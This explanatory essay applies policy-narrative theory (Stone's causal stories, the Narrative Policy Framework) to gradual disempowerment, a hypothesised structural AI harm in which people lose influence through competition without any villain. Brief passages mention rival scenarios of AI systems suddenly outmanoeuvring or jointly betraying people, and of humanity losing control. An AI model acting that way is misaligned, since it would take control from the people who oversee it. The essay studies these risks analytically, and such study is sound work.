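# Causal stories and policy narratives for AI harms that have no villain

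## What is an AI harm without a villain, and why does it need a story?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, introduced the term. In the paper's account, earlier discussion of catastrophic AI risk mostly dealt with people who deliberately misuse the technology, or with an AI system that suddenly acts against humans to gain power. Gradual disempowerment requires neither. A firm might automate its purchasing department because its competitors have done so, a ministry might let software draft its regulations because the software is quicker, and someone might turn to a chatbot because it is more patient than their friends. Each decision makes sense to the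 person who makes it, but many millions of them together could produce a society that people no longer steer.

An AI harm without a villain is a structural harm, meaning that incentives and interactions among many actors produce it and no single actor's act or intention explains it. Campaigners and legislators tend to explain a public problem by telling a story about it, and the story often has a villain, a party that caused the harm. It is not obvious what story they should tell when no single party did.

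### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The argument starts by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human beings at all. Kulveit and colleagues call present-day systems "fairly aligned", meaning that they satisfy what humans want fairly well, though not perfectly. This is partly because people control these systems explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has earned a wage too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and payments to labour have taken about 60% of it for more than a century. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which has pushed governments to educate their populations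 and give them rights. Even a harmful ideology needs living people to carry it, which has somewhat limited the damage it can do. Nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without this dependence, so its effect is easy to overlook.

Competition then removes the need for people. If AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than staff do, about investment or supply chains for instance, a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that does not. A worker also takes years to train and comes with a minimum wage, social security contributions and income tax, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation even more attractive. Governments feel similar pressure from rival governments. The story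 has no villain because, in this account, those who give in to the pressure eventually displace those who resist. A scrupulous chief executive who refuses to automate may change little except which company does it.

As the dependence weakens, so does the reason to look after people. The paper's main evidence is an analogy with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other rents rather than on taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they have less reason to listen to anyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in much the same position. It might also have automated its police and armed forces, removing the officers who could refuse an order. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" (a kind of robot tax), borrows the analogy and concludes that governments should pass the tax now, while they still have an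 incentive to. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is a poor description of the two Gulf states. The error matters to the argument because people can be comfortable and still have very little say. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which incomes hold up and GDP grows while human beings make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

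AI would also amplify the effects of existing bad incentives. Markets, bureaucracies and media reward some outcomes that hurt people, and a more capable system may pursue those rewards more effectively than a human employee would.

In the last step, losses spread from one system to another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can run in any direction, so we can't count on the state to rein in the economy, or on culture to rein in the state. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Rescue attempts can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and hands the money out, citizens keep their income but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. If losses of this kind reinforce each other for long enough, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes,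 which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

All this is reasoning from mechanisms and analogies. Nobody has measured the process as a whole, though Kulveit and colleagues list indicators that somebody could build, such as AI's share of GDP or the complexity of legislation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted technological progress in AI. This objection applies to the second step above. If AI remains worse than people in many important roles, competition gives firms and countries no reason to replace people in those roles, and the dependence survives. The hypothesis therefore rests partly on a technical forecast and partly on a political one, that firms and countries will fail to agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but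 they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

According to the paper, the risk arises "without any coordinated power-seeking", and the process can run on individuals and institutions following their local incentives. For example, companies that build AI resist some regulation to protect future profits, states compete in AI research for economic and strategic advantage, and some people try to reduce the stigma on romantic relationships with chatbots. Other writers have since described the same pattern at different scales. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity as a whole has no seat of authority and no explicit objectives, so it can lose control as local delegations accumulate, many of them rational. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, sketches a small-scale version in which teams of humans and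 AI produce work that fits human values less well than the work of humans alone, but win the business because they are more efficient.

Someone may still be responsible for a harm even if nobody coordinated to seek power. A company that lobbies against a safety law acts on purpose, whether or not it wants people to lose influence. Critics dispute whether the harm lacks culprits.

### Accident, misuse and structure

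Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, supplied the vocabulary for harms of this kind several years earlier. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly when they did so with malice, as with a faked video meant to disrupt an election. Accidents meant an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, and so to remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit or improving the software. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's environment and incentives, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

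Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural causes by imagining that a single agent, such as the malicious user or the careless engineer, behaves better. If the risk would fall a good deal, misuse or accident describes the case well enough, but if it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the structure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about this, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. If the reading is right, the railways did harm while working as designed, and nobody misused them.

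More than one of the three perspectives can fit the same event. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A reporter could trace the death to the software, the engineers, the chief executive or the market, and each story would be true.

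Gradual disempowerment passes the structural test more cleanly than the Uber crash does, at least if the account of competition is correct. Every AI system in the scenario can do what its owner asked of it, and replacing one decision-maker with a better one leaves the pressure on all the others. But the crash had a victim, a date and a handful of engineers, and gradual disempowerment offers a storyteller no such last step to stop at. (Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a neighbouring idea, accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse beyond recovery.)

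### Conditions and problems

People live with many things they dislike, such as long winters or the decline of the town centre, and mostly do not hold politicians responsible for them. The political scientist John Kingdon called such things conditions. In his usage, a condition becomes a problem when people come to believe that they should do something about it. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) uses this definition and examines how the change happens.

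Kingdon named three ways a condition gets noticed. Indicators are routinely collected figures, such as an unemployment rate. Focusing events are accidents or crises that make the condition vivid. Feedback is information about how existing policies are working. Knaggård argues that none of these means anything politically until someone frames it by explaining what the matter is about, why it happened, who is to blame and what anyone can do about it. She studies climate policy in Sweden and internationally between 1975 and 2007. Rising carbon dioxide figures and a hurricane are separate facts. Once scientists had presented both as results of human greenhouse gas emissions that threaten societies, the sensible response was to emit less. If people had attributed the same warming to the sun, the sensible policy would have been to build sea walls.

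An account of cause therefore presents the matter as something other than fate and identifies something a government could change. Deborah Stone, also a political scientist, called such accounts causal stories in a 1989 article for Political Science Quarterly, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four types as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Blame is also on Knaggård's list, but the climate case suggests that the other elements can be present without it. "Human emissions" is a fairly precise cause, and nearly everyone with a car or a boiler contributes to it.

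Gradual disempowerment is poorly suited to all three of Kingdon's routes to attention. The usual indicators could mislead, because an economy may grow quickly while people lose their say in it. Focusing events draw attention to sudden harms more than gradual ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, imagines governments that keep rushing emergency relief to whichever sector is visibly collapsing while neglecting the slow erosion of people's economic role. Feedback may also fail, especially in culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences by which people judge it, so people living through a drift caused by AI may never feel it as a loss, because their preferences would have changed too. This can't be true of everyone, since somebody had to notice the drift to write the paper,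 but it is plausible that a few specialists would see a problem where most people saw a change in taste. The paper also accepts that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses when they experience them, so a campaign about jobs or elections has a better chance than one about culture.

### Three levels of political traction

"Getting political action" can mean several things, and a story that achieves one of them may not achieve the others. Political traction here covers three outcomes:

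- public attention, when people and the media notice and discuss the matter;
- a place on an official agenda, when a legislature, ministry or regulator takes it up, for instance in a hearing or a bill;
- an adopted rule, when a public authority formally makes a law, regulation or other policy.

Research on policymaking gives good reasons to keep them apart. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this research for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. In Kingdon's model, an issue gets onto the agenda when three streams (problems, worked-out proposals, and political events such as elections) meet during a brief "policy window". The model did little to explain why so many issues reach the agenda and then go no further. Later scholars added a second window for the decision itself, in which party numbers and veto powers matter more. Someone who has won a hearing on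 AI and human influence has got through only the first window.

Public attention does not reliably put an issue on the policy agenda either. Signé reports a study by Schiff (2024) of social media and the US Congress, in which public attention to AI led policymakers' attention only when the public was discussing the economic side of AI. Public discussion of its ethical implications had no such effect, even though policymakers were taking more interest in ethics debates. The study covers one legislature, and the finding concerns agendas, not laws. If it holds more widely, public concern about how gradual disempowerment affects wages could draw Congress's attention, while concern about its effects on culture and self-government could fail to do so.

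Research by Birkland (1998), which Signé also covers, found that a focusing event does not always open a policy window. That depends on existing public interest, on organised groups that are ready to mobilise, and on how clear the causes and harms are. Structural harms lack clear causes, and naming a culprit is the quickest way to provide one, although the climate case shows that a cause can be clear without a culprit.

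If politics rewards stories with culprits, people who take gradual disempowerment seriously face a dilemma, because that harm may have no culprit. They could describe the incentives as they see them and risk that no legislature acts. Or they could blame a company, an industry or a handful of executives, and risk a law that punishes the culprit but leaves the competition unchanged.

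## How do Stone's causal stories work, and which one fits gradual disempowerment?

Campaigners can describe someone as partly responsible for a harm without making them a villain. Stone (1989), in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, sorted explanations of public problems into four kinds and described how political rivals try to move a problem from one kind to another. She also discussed explanations that fit none of the four because they point to a whole system of causes, and she thought these did badly in politics. Explanations of gradual disempowerment look a lot like these.

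### The four causal stories

Stone distinguishes between events in the natural world and events in the social world. Natural events have physical causes but nobody intends them, as when a cold front meets a warm one and produces a storm. With social events, it makes sense to ask what someone wanted. A farmer ruined by fraud has someone to sue, unlike a farmer ruined by drought. Anyone who wants the government to act on a misfortune therefore has to persuade people that it belongs, at least partly, to the social world.

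She then asks whether someone guided the action that led to a harm and whether someone intended the consequence. The two answers give a table with four cells.

| | Nobody intended the consequence | Someone intended the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided action | Accidental: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok | Mechanical: people or machines that automatically carry out someone else's will |
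| Purposeful action | Inadvertent: side effects, carelessness, neglect | Intentional: assault, oppression, conspiracies that succeed |

Accidental causes leave nobody to blame. If a hurricane destroys a town, the government can help the victims and perhaps pay for stronger houses, but it has no one to punish.

Intentional causes are at the other extreme. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of cigarette manufacturers who sold tobacco after receiving evidence that it was harmful. Strictly speaking, the manufacturers wanted profits and did not want anyone to get cancer, but the chapter counts anyone who "knowingly caused harm" as an intentional cause. This is broader than Stone's question about what someone intended. The difference between knowing that an action will cause harm and wanting the harm matters a good deal for AI.

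Inadvertent causes are purposeful actions with results that nobody wanted. The chapter's example is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a US law that aimed to close achievement gaps between pupils. Schools concentrated on bringing everyone up to a general standard in reading and mathematics, so they taught to the test and neglected art, history and music. Stone also puts carelessness and neglect in this cell, so an inadvertent story can be fairly harsh. For example, most people would want a landlord taken to court if he never had the boiler checked and it poisoned the tenants, even though he didn't intend to harm them.

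In a mechanical cause, someone intends the result but acts through an intermediary. In a passage that the chapter quotes, Stone describes objects that have no will of their own, but that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce particular results. The intermediary can also be a person. An official who applies a regulation to the letter, without using any judgement, is carrying out the will of whoever wrote it. People then argue about how much control the intermediary had and how much belonged to the person who intended the result.

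### How rivals move a problem

An accuser usually wants to prove that the harm was intended, while the accused wants it seen as an accident. If neither succeeds, both may settle for inadvertence, because the accuser can still allege carelessness and the accused can say that nobody could have known.

People also shift blame between humans and machines. In 2018 Hawaii sent a false emergency alert about an incoming ballistic missile, causing widespread panic. *Developing Causal Stories* recounts that human error set off the alert, but that officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it.

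*Policy Paradox* (Stone, 2012), a textbook on political argument, lists several such moves. One side can argue that a problem is an accident of nature. The other can reply that human beings caused it, or that the people responsible secretly wanted the result. A subtler move is to say that they accepted the harm as a calculated risk. Suppose a carmaker estimates that a cheap fuel tank will kill about thirty people a year, and sells the car anyway. The company did not want anyone to die and could not have known who would. But once a journalist has the estimate, every death looks like part of a decision. An advocate can use statistics this way to make apparent bad luck look almost intentional.

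Much depends on who wins these arguments. Stone names four things that a successful causal story can do:

- challenge an existing social order, or protect it;
- make particular people responsible, so that they have to stop, change what they do, pay compensation or face punishment;
- give someone the authority to fix the problem;
- create alliances among people who discover that the same party has harmed them.

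Stone uses drunk driving as an example. Law and custom mostly blame the driver, but one could also trace the deaths to the design of cars or roads, or to slow ambulances. If the driver is the cause, police and judges are the people to fix it, and carmakers don't have to change anything. If the car is the cause, the job falls to engineers and safety regulators, and a sober motorist and a drunk driver's passenger have the same complaint against the manufacturer. *11.373 Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy*, a set of MIT course notes, paraphrases her general point that there is always a choice about which factor in a chain of causes to address, and that different choices place the burden of reform on different people.

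The notes also mention Stone's view that science partly constrains which causal stories succeed, and they include a question for students about what exactly the constraint is. Engineers can measure how a fuel tank behaves in a crash, but no measurement will settle whether the driver, the carmaker or the road authority ought to have prevented the death.

### Complex causes

Stone uses the term "complex causes" for explanations that involve no single actor or action, and describes several kinds. In a complicated technical system such as a nuclear plant, small failures can combine in ways that no operator could foresee. In large organisations, long-established routines and incentives can cause harm. In historical explanations, past choices gave people a stake in keeping things as they are, so the same pattern repeats.

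The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment draws on all of these, with its losses that spread between systems, its local incentives and its vanishing skills.

Stone thought complex causes were not very useful in politics because they do not offer "a single locus of control", anyone who could plausibly take responsibility, or a point where a reformer could apply pressure. She saw a standing tension between social scientists, who tend to find complex causes, and people in politics, who look for simple and immediate ones.

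Stone also argues that complex causes often work much like accidents in politics. If nobody controls the whole system, nobody intended the outcome, so nobody is responsible. An economist might attribute a housing shortage to zoning, interest rates, migration and building costs because she wants the government to deal with all of them, but a minister can use the same explanation to justify doing nothing.

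In *Policy Paradox*, however, Stone also says that advocates can use complexity, by arguing that a cause is so complex that only large, society-wide changes in policy could affect it. People who talk about complexity are therefore not always making excuses. This doesn't quite contradict her earlier view, because an explanation that is a poor way to win a quick law might still suit a movement that wants to reorganise something.

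### One benefits office, told five ways

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A regional benefits office employs twelve caseworkers to hear appeals. When the office stops someone's disability payment, that person can meet a caseworker and explain that the form had no box for an illness that comes and goes. Sometimes the caseworker agrees. Every year the finance ministry cuts the office's budget and publishes a ranking of offices by cost per appeal. Two neighbouring offices buy an AI system that decides appeals within a day. They rise in the ranking, and the ministry suggests that other offices learn from them, so the first office's director buys the system too.

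The system applies the rules correctly, makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, and cuts the waiting time from five months to two days. Three years later, all the caseworkers have left. Claimants have nobody to persuade, the ministry has begun to write rules that the system can apply easily, and the director can no longer go back to human hearings. Very few people have lost money that the rules entitled them to, but claimants no longer have any influence over how the office treats them, and the office can no longer change course.

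*As an accident.* The minister tells parliament that the population is ageing, that claims are rising, and that technology is changing this kind of work everywhere. Nobody chose any of this. If he is right, the sensible thing is to help people cope, perhaps with a telephone helpline and a small hardship fund. (He could not blame a machine that ran amok, because the machine did nothing of the kind.)

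In the *mechanical cause* version, the caseworkers' union points out that the system does what its buyers asked for. They asked for correct decisions at low cost, but didn't ask for a system that listens. The last few caseworkers had to approve forty decisions an hour, which left them about as little freedom as the software. In this story, whoever wrote the specification is responsible, and the remedy is to change the instructions. A new contract could require the system to pass unusual cases to a person with the time and authority to overrule it.

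In the *inadvertent cause* version, an auditor finds that the director wanted to shorten the queue and succeeded, but didn't consider what would happen to the claimants' influence or her own staff's skills. The remedy is to run a pilot, assess the impact and consult claimants next time, and to keep a few people in the office who know how to hear an appeal. Officials can easily accept this version because nobody has to resign, but it may leave the public thinking that the government can't be trusted to fix the problem.

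In the intentional-cause version, a claimants' group says that the ministry wanted fewer successful appeals and knew that people give up when they have nobody to talk to. The group wants the minister's resignation, compensation for claimants and a ban on automated appeals. It needs evidence of intent, ideally a memo. If it finds only a forecast that savings would come partly from people who give up, it can argue calculated risk instead, saying that the ministry knew the forecast and went ahead.

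In the complex-cause version, a researcher explains that the director was judged by the league table, the ministry answered to voters who wanted lower taxes, and the supplier answered to its investors. Once enough caseworkers had left, training new ones cost more than any single office could justify. The remedy is to change the conditions for every office at once. Parliament could guarantee a human hearing by law and pay for it everywhere, so that no office gains by dropping it. The ministry could also stop ranking offices by cost.

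These people could agree on nearly every fact and still want different remedies, except for the claimants' group, which alleges a motive that the others don't. Some of the remedies would also work better than others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural causes, which is to imagine a single agent behaving better, helps to show which. If a wiser director took over and refused to buy the system, her office would drop to the bottom of the table, and within a few years the ministry would merge it with a neighbour that bought the system long ago. Replacing the minister does little good either if his successor keeps the same budget rules. So the inadvertent and intentional versions both lead to remedies that could leave the outcome roughly unchanged.

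The researcher's remedy would probably work, which shows that Stone's complaint about complex causes does not hold everywhere. The causes of what happened in the office are complex, but a reformer could still apply pressure through parliament, which has authority over all the competing offices. No such body has authority over companies in a world market or governments that compete in AI. Gradual disempowerment looks harder to fix than the benefits office mostly because it lacks that authority, rather than because its causes are complex.

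### Inadvertent or mechanical?

Stone's two questions are easiest to answer about one action and one result. Gradual disempowerment involves many millions of actions, and the answers depend on how many of them one considers. The director's purchase was purposeful and had the consequence she intended, cheaper and faster appeals, so on its own it is a success. But nobody intended what happens when every office, firm and ministry does the same.

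Gradual disempowerment fits Stone's "inadvertent" category in part, since people act on purpose but don't intend the harm. It differs from the usual inadvertent story, which blames ignorance or carelessness and aims to inform people or make them take more care. In the No Child Left Behind example, lawmakers could have written a different law if they had foreseen the narrower curriculum. But the director could have foreseen everything and still bought the system, because her office would not have survived otherwise. If the account of competition is right, better information would change rather little.

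The inadvertent story may also stop being plausible. People can say that nobody could have known only until somebody publishes a warning, and Kulveit and colleagues published theirs in 2025. A chief executive who has read it and automates anyway foresees the harm but doesn't want it, and she believes, perhaps correctly, that it will happen whatever her company does. Anyone who counts knowing harm as intentional, as *Developing Causal Stories* does with the cigarette makers, could put her in the same cell of Stone's table as them. That seems unfair, because a tobacco company that stopped selling cigarettes would at least stop harming its own customers, whereas her company's restraint might achieve almost nothing. But a campaigner could still put her there by using Stone's idea of calculated risk. The table has no separate place for people who foresee a harm, don't want it and contribute to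 it under pressure, and many of the people in this scenario could end up in that position.

The "mechanical" story also has advantages. An AI system that decides appeals is almost a literal example of Stone's definition, since humans designed and trained it to produce certain results. Executives under heavy competition may also resemble the official who applies a regulation to the letter. A mechanical story would direct attention to the instructions, which is closer to the structural remedy than telling everyone to be more careful.

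A mechanical story, however, needs someone whose will the machine carries out. In the benefits office, the finance ministry is a plausible candidate because it designed the league table, although it wanted savings and had no wish to reduce anyone's influence. It is hard to find any candidate in a world market, because nobody designed competition between AI companies the way a ministry designs a league table. If competition leaves executives so little choice that they are parts of a machine, their actions are unguided. Unguided actions with unintended results belong in the accidental cell, along with events such as bad weather. Stone says complex causes tend to end up there too, and that classification would suit any company that wants to present its actions as inevitable progress.

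Writers on causal stories also disagree about where the mechanical cell begins. Stone's table puts machines that run amok under accidents. *Developing Causal Stories* puts mechanical errors, including the flaw that Hawaii's officials complained of, under mechanical causes. Hwang (2024), in *The complex interplay of causal narratives in public policy and political discourse*, counts system failures as mechanical too, with the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 as an example. The word "mechanical" invites this reading, and *11.373 Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy* describes the boundaries between the types as fuzzy. The confusion matters more for AI than for most policy problems, because a system that malfunctions and a system that does what its owner asked call for very different responses. An engineer can repair a faulty system, but in gradual disempowerment the systems can work perfectly.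 If people take "mechanical" to mean "faulty", they will probably ask for better software.

On balance, "inadvertent" is the better fit for the decisions people make, because they act on purpose but don't intend the harm. It fits as long as nobody concludes that more information would be enough to prevent that harm. "Mechanical" fits some of the parts, such as the software and the official who signs whatever it produces. It could fit more of them later if AI systems keep carrying out old instructions that nobody has the skill or authority to revise. Lobbying against a safety law is purposeful and its effect is intended, so it belongs in the intentional cell even if the rest of the process does not. The process as a whole is a complex cause, which has no cell in Stone's table.

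### How much depends on the type of story?

Gradual disempowerment would be in a very weak position if the type of causal story decided which problems win political action. Stone's categories do seem to make some difference. McBeth's *The Portneuf School of Narrative* names Stone's *Policy Paradox* as one of the two works that most influenced the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF), a research programme that codes and tests policy stories. NPF researchers treat the causal mechanism as one element of these stories. Adams's *Individual Interpretation Matters* (2012) found in an experiment that intentional versions of a land-use dispute could strongly influence students' opinions.

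However, changing someone's opinion does not necessarily put a problem on an official agenda. *Setting the Environmental Agenda in Canada and the United States* (2009) compares how dioxins and radon fared on the two countries' agendas up to mid-1990. Dioxins from pulp mills, which have an obvious industrial source, reached both agendas at about the same time. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in houses, so the most natural story about it is an accidental one. It reached the US regulatory agenda in 1986 but had still not become a significant regulatory issue in Canada by mid-1990. Radon seeps out of the ground the same way in both countries, so something other than the physical cause must explain the difference. Advocates in the two countries may have told different stories about it, or one government may have been more willing to listen. Either way, the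 US case shows that a harm can reach a government's agenda even when it begins without a culprit.

Stone thought that a causal story's success depends on more than its type. A story is more likely to prevail if the people who tell it are prominent and have access to the media, if it agrees with deeply held values and the national mood, and if its implied remedy does not radically redistribute power or wealth. Campaigners against gradual disempowerment could meet most of these conditions. Many prominent people worry about AI, and few voters want to lose their influence over the state.

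The condition about power and wealth is the difficult one to meet. Limits on automation or heavy taxes on AI profits would take money and freedom from some of the richest companies in the world, and a government that adopted them alone might fear falling behind its rivals. So if legislatures fail to act, the lack of a villain may be only part of the reason. A campaign with a convincing culprit would still have to ask for these limits or taxes, unless it settled for punishing the culprit.

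## How does the Narrative Policy Framework read a story with no villain?

Stone's causal stories cover what people say caused a public problem. The Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) also covers other parts of what they say, such as who suffers, who could help and what the government ought to do. Researchers who use it split a text into these parts and count them, so that they can compare, say, a union leaflet with a scholarly paper. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis qualifies as a policy narrative even though it has no villain, but nobody can calculate the NPF's best-known score for it. If a coder counts competition as a villain, the hypothesis gets the most hostile score possible.

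### Origin, assumptions and levels

Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) in 2010, but it grew out of an argument about ten years older. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues recount in *The Narrative Policy Framework* that critics attacked a 1999 collection of policy theories for leaving out postpositivism. Postpositivists study how people give policies meaning through stories and shared understandings, and they tend to treat the content of each story as unique. The theorists in the collection wanted clear concepts and predictions that evidence could refute. The NPF's founders tried to satisfy both camps by accepting that stories shape what people take to be real while still counting the parts of stories.

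Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, set out five assumptions, which they say researchers usually leave untested:

- The world exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but policy depends on how people interpret it.
- Interpretations vary within limits, because people rely on their identities and existing beliefs to make sense of things.
- Stories about very different subjects have the same kinds of parts, so researchers can categorise and count them.
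- Stories work at three levels at the same time.
- People mainly think, reason and communicate in stories. The founders call this model of the person *homo narrans*, the storytelling human.

The three levels are the individual, the group, and the institution or culture. At the individual level, researchers mostly run experiments to test whether stories change people's opinions. At the group level, they study what campaigners, companies and parties write to win an argument. The third level concerns broad, lasting stories, such as "progress is good". Shanahan and colleagues point out that ordinary policy disputes take place inside these broad stories. For example, one side wants the market to decide what progress is, while the other wants the government to regulate so that progress happens. Gradual disempowerment does not easily fit this pattern because it casts doubt on the broad story itself.

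Coding a campaign document is group-level analysis. The codes show how the campaign built its story, but researchers need an experiment or a survey to find out whether anyone believed it.

### Coding a text

The benefits office that replaced its caseworkers with an AI system can supply a text. Suppose the caseworkers' union hands out this leaflet:

> A league table has emptied our hearing rooms. The finance ministry drew it up, the software company profited from it, and the minister calls the result progress. Disabled people have nobody to talk to, and twelve caseworkers are out of work. Our union has drafted a bill that would guarantee everyone a human hearing.

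A coder starts with the *setting*, which includes the laws, places, evidence and economic conditions that the narrator takes for granted or argues about. Here the setting is a benefits system with a budget and a ranking of offices.

The *characters* come next. The disabled claimants and the caseworkers are victims. The ministry, the company and the minister are villains, and the union has cast itself as the hero. (Some researchers add other roles, such as allies or people who benefit from a policy.)

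The *plot* connects the characters to each other and to the setting over time. NPF researchers have mostly borrowed their list of plots from Stone. The leaflet is a story of decline, in which things used to be better and are getting worse. The *moral* is the policy solution, here the bill.

The coder also records the *causal mechanism*, which is whichever of Stone's four causal stories the text uses to assign blame. Shanahan and colleagues class this as a strategy rather than a structural part, because storytellers can arrange the same characters to suggest malice or carelessness. The union seems to hint at malice. Another strategy is to widen or narrow the *scope of conflict*. Campaigners who think they are losing tend to say that many people bear the costs and a few get the benefits, hoping to recruit more supporters. In a dispute over a wind farm off Cape Cod, the losing side told the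 story this way 88% of the time and the winning side 46%.

Under the Narrative Policy Framework, a text counts as a policy narrative if it has at least one character and refers to some public policy, so a story can qualify without a villain.

Real studies need a list of permitted codes and a check that different coders apply them the same way. Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty (2022), in *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift*, coded 164 documents about US cities and other jurisdictions that limit cooperation with federal deportation efforts. They recorded whether each character on a long list, from Congress to taxpayers, appeared as a hero, a villain or a victim. They then measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

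### The devil–angel score

In 1987 the political scientist Paul Sabatier and two colleagues described what they called the devil shift, a tendency for political rivals to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they really are. NPF researchers treat it as a strategy that a storyteller can choose. They added the opposite strategy, the angel shift, in which a group stresses its own ability to solve the problem. A single score covers both:

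(H − V) / (H + V)

H is the number of heroes in a document and V the number of villains. The score runs from −1 (only villains) to +1 (only heroes). The union's leaflet has one hero and three villains, so it scores (1 − 3) / (1 + 3) = −0.5. This is about as hostile as the average document by opponents of sanctuary cities in Smith-Walter and colleagues' study, which scored −0.495. Documents by supporters averaged −0.075.

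Researchers have not always counted heroes and villains in the same way. A 2013 article printed the formula with an error that left out any hero other than the storyteller. Heikkila and colleagues cleared this up with one of its authors in 2014, but several studies used the 2013 version. Smith-Walter and colleagues count every hero and every villain. Shanahan and colleagues describe a narrower measure that compares how often storytellers cast their opponents in the debate as villains with how often they cast themselves as heroes. On this measure, if the software company takes no part in the debate about the bill, the union has only two opponents, the ministry and the minister, and the leaflet scores (1 − 2) / (1 + 2), or about −0.33.

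The score also doesn't measure how powerful or malicious the villains are, although Sabatier's idea was about their power and malice. A document with no hero scores −1 whether its villains are one mildly negligent official or ten murderers. A document with no heroes and no villains has no score, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The evidence is mixed on whether the winning side in politics prefers the angel shift or the devil shift. In the Cape Cod dispute, the winning coalition moved from a devil shift to an angel shift. Two other studies that Shanahan and colleagues review found no link between these strategies and winning, and in a third the winners used the devil shift. A score of −0.5 therefore describes the leaflet reasonably well but doesn't predict what will happen to the bill.

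### The solidarity shift

The devil–angel score leaves out victims, which is a serious gap for a story whose clearest character is one. Smith-Walter and colleagues proposed a second score, the solidarity shift, to measure how far a document relies on them:

(VI − (H + V)) / (VI + (H + V))

VI is the number of victims. A document whose only characters are victims scores +1, and one with no victims scores −1. The leaflet has two victims and four other characters, so it scores (2 − 4) / (2 + 4), or about −0.33. Shanahan, McBeth and Jones (2022), in *Innovations and Future Directions for the Narrative Policy Framework*, welcomed the measure as a strategy that had been missing from the NPF.

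The measure is sensible, but the first results are hard to accept. Smith-Walter and colleagues report average solidarity scores of 0.506 for supporters of sanctuary cities and 0.609 for opponents, and conclude that opponents relied more on victims relative to other characters. But they also report that the average supporter's document had 4.63 victims, 2.38 heroes and 2.56 villains, which the formula scores at about −0.03. The average opponent's document had 2.44 victims, 1.83 heroes and 5.14 villains, which scores about −0.48. The average of many scores doesn't have to match the score of an average document, but a gap this large, with the order of the two sides reversed, suggests a mistake somewhere. All the opponents' documents also came from one organisation, the Center for Immigration Studies.

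The reasoning behind the measure is also hard to apply to gradual disempowerment. Smith-Walter and colleagues had in mind a storyteller who persuades an audience to act on behalf of somebody else, such as an immigrant who can't vote. If the victim is humanity, the storyteller and the audience are victims too, so an appeal to solidarity becomes an appeal to self-interest.

An older measure, which Brewer (2019) called the impotent shift, may fit better. In this shift, storytellers stress that they are victims and play down their own ability to solve the problem. Brewer looked for it in a dispute over a bridge project in the US Pacific Northwest and found it on neither side. Researchers come fairly close to it when they warn that humanity, themselves included, may lose control and that they have no good plan for preventing this.

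### The executive summary, line by line

Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment opens with a five-paragraph executive summary. A coder reading it in order might record the following.

| Passage, in paraphrase | Code |
|---|---|
| Most AI risk scenarios involve AI systems that suddenly outmanoeuvre people or betray them together | Setting: a rival story, which has a villain |
| Gradual progress could disempower people even if nobody coordinates to seek power | Victim: humanity. Causal mechanism: no intention to cause the result |
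| The main driver is that machines become more competitive than people at work, decisions, art and even companionship | Cause: competition from machines |
| New technology has usually made people better off | Setting: the broad story that progress is good |
| Economies, states and cultures have served people because they needed people, and may soon stop needing them | Plot: the turning point |
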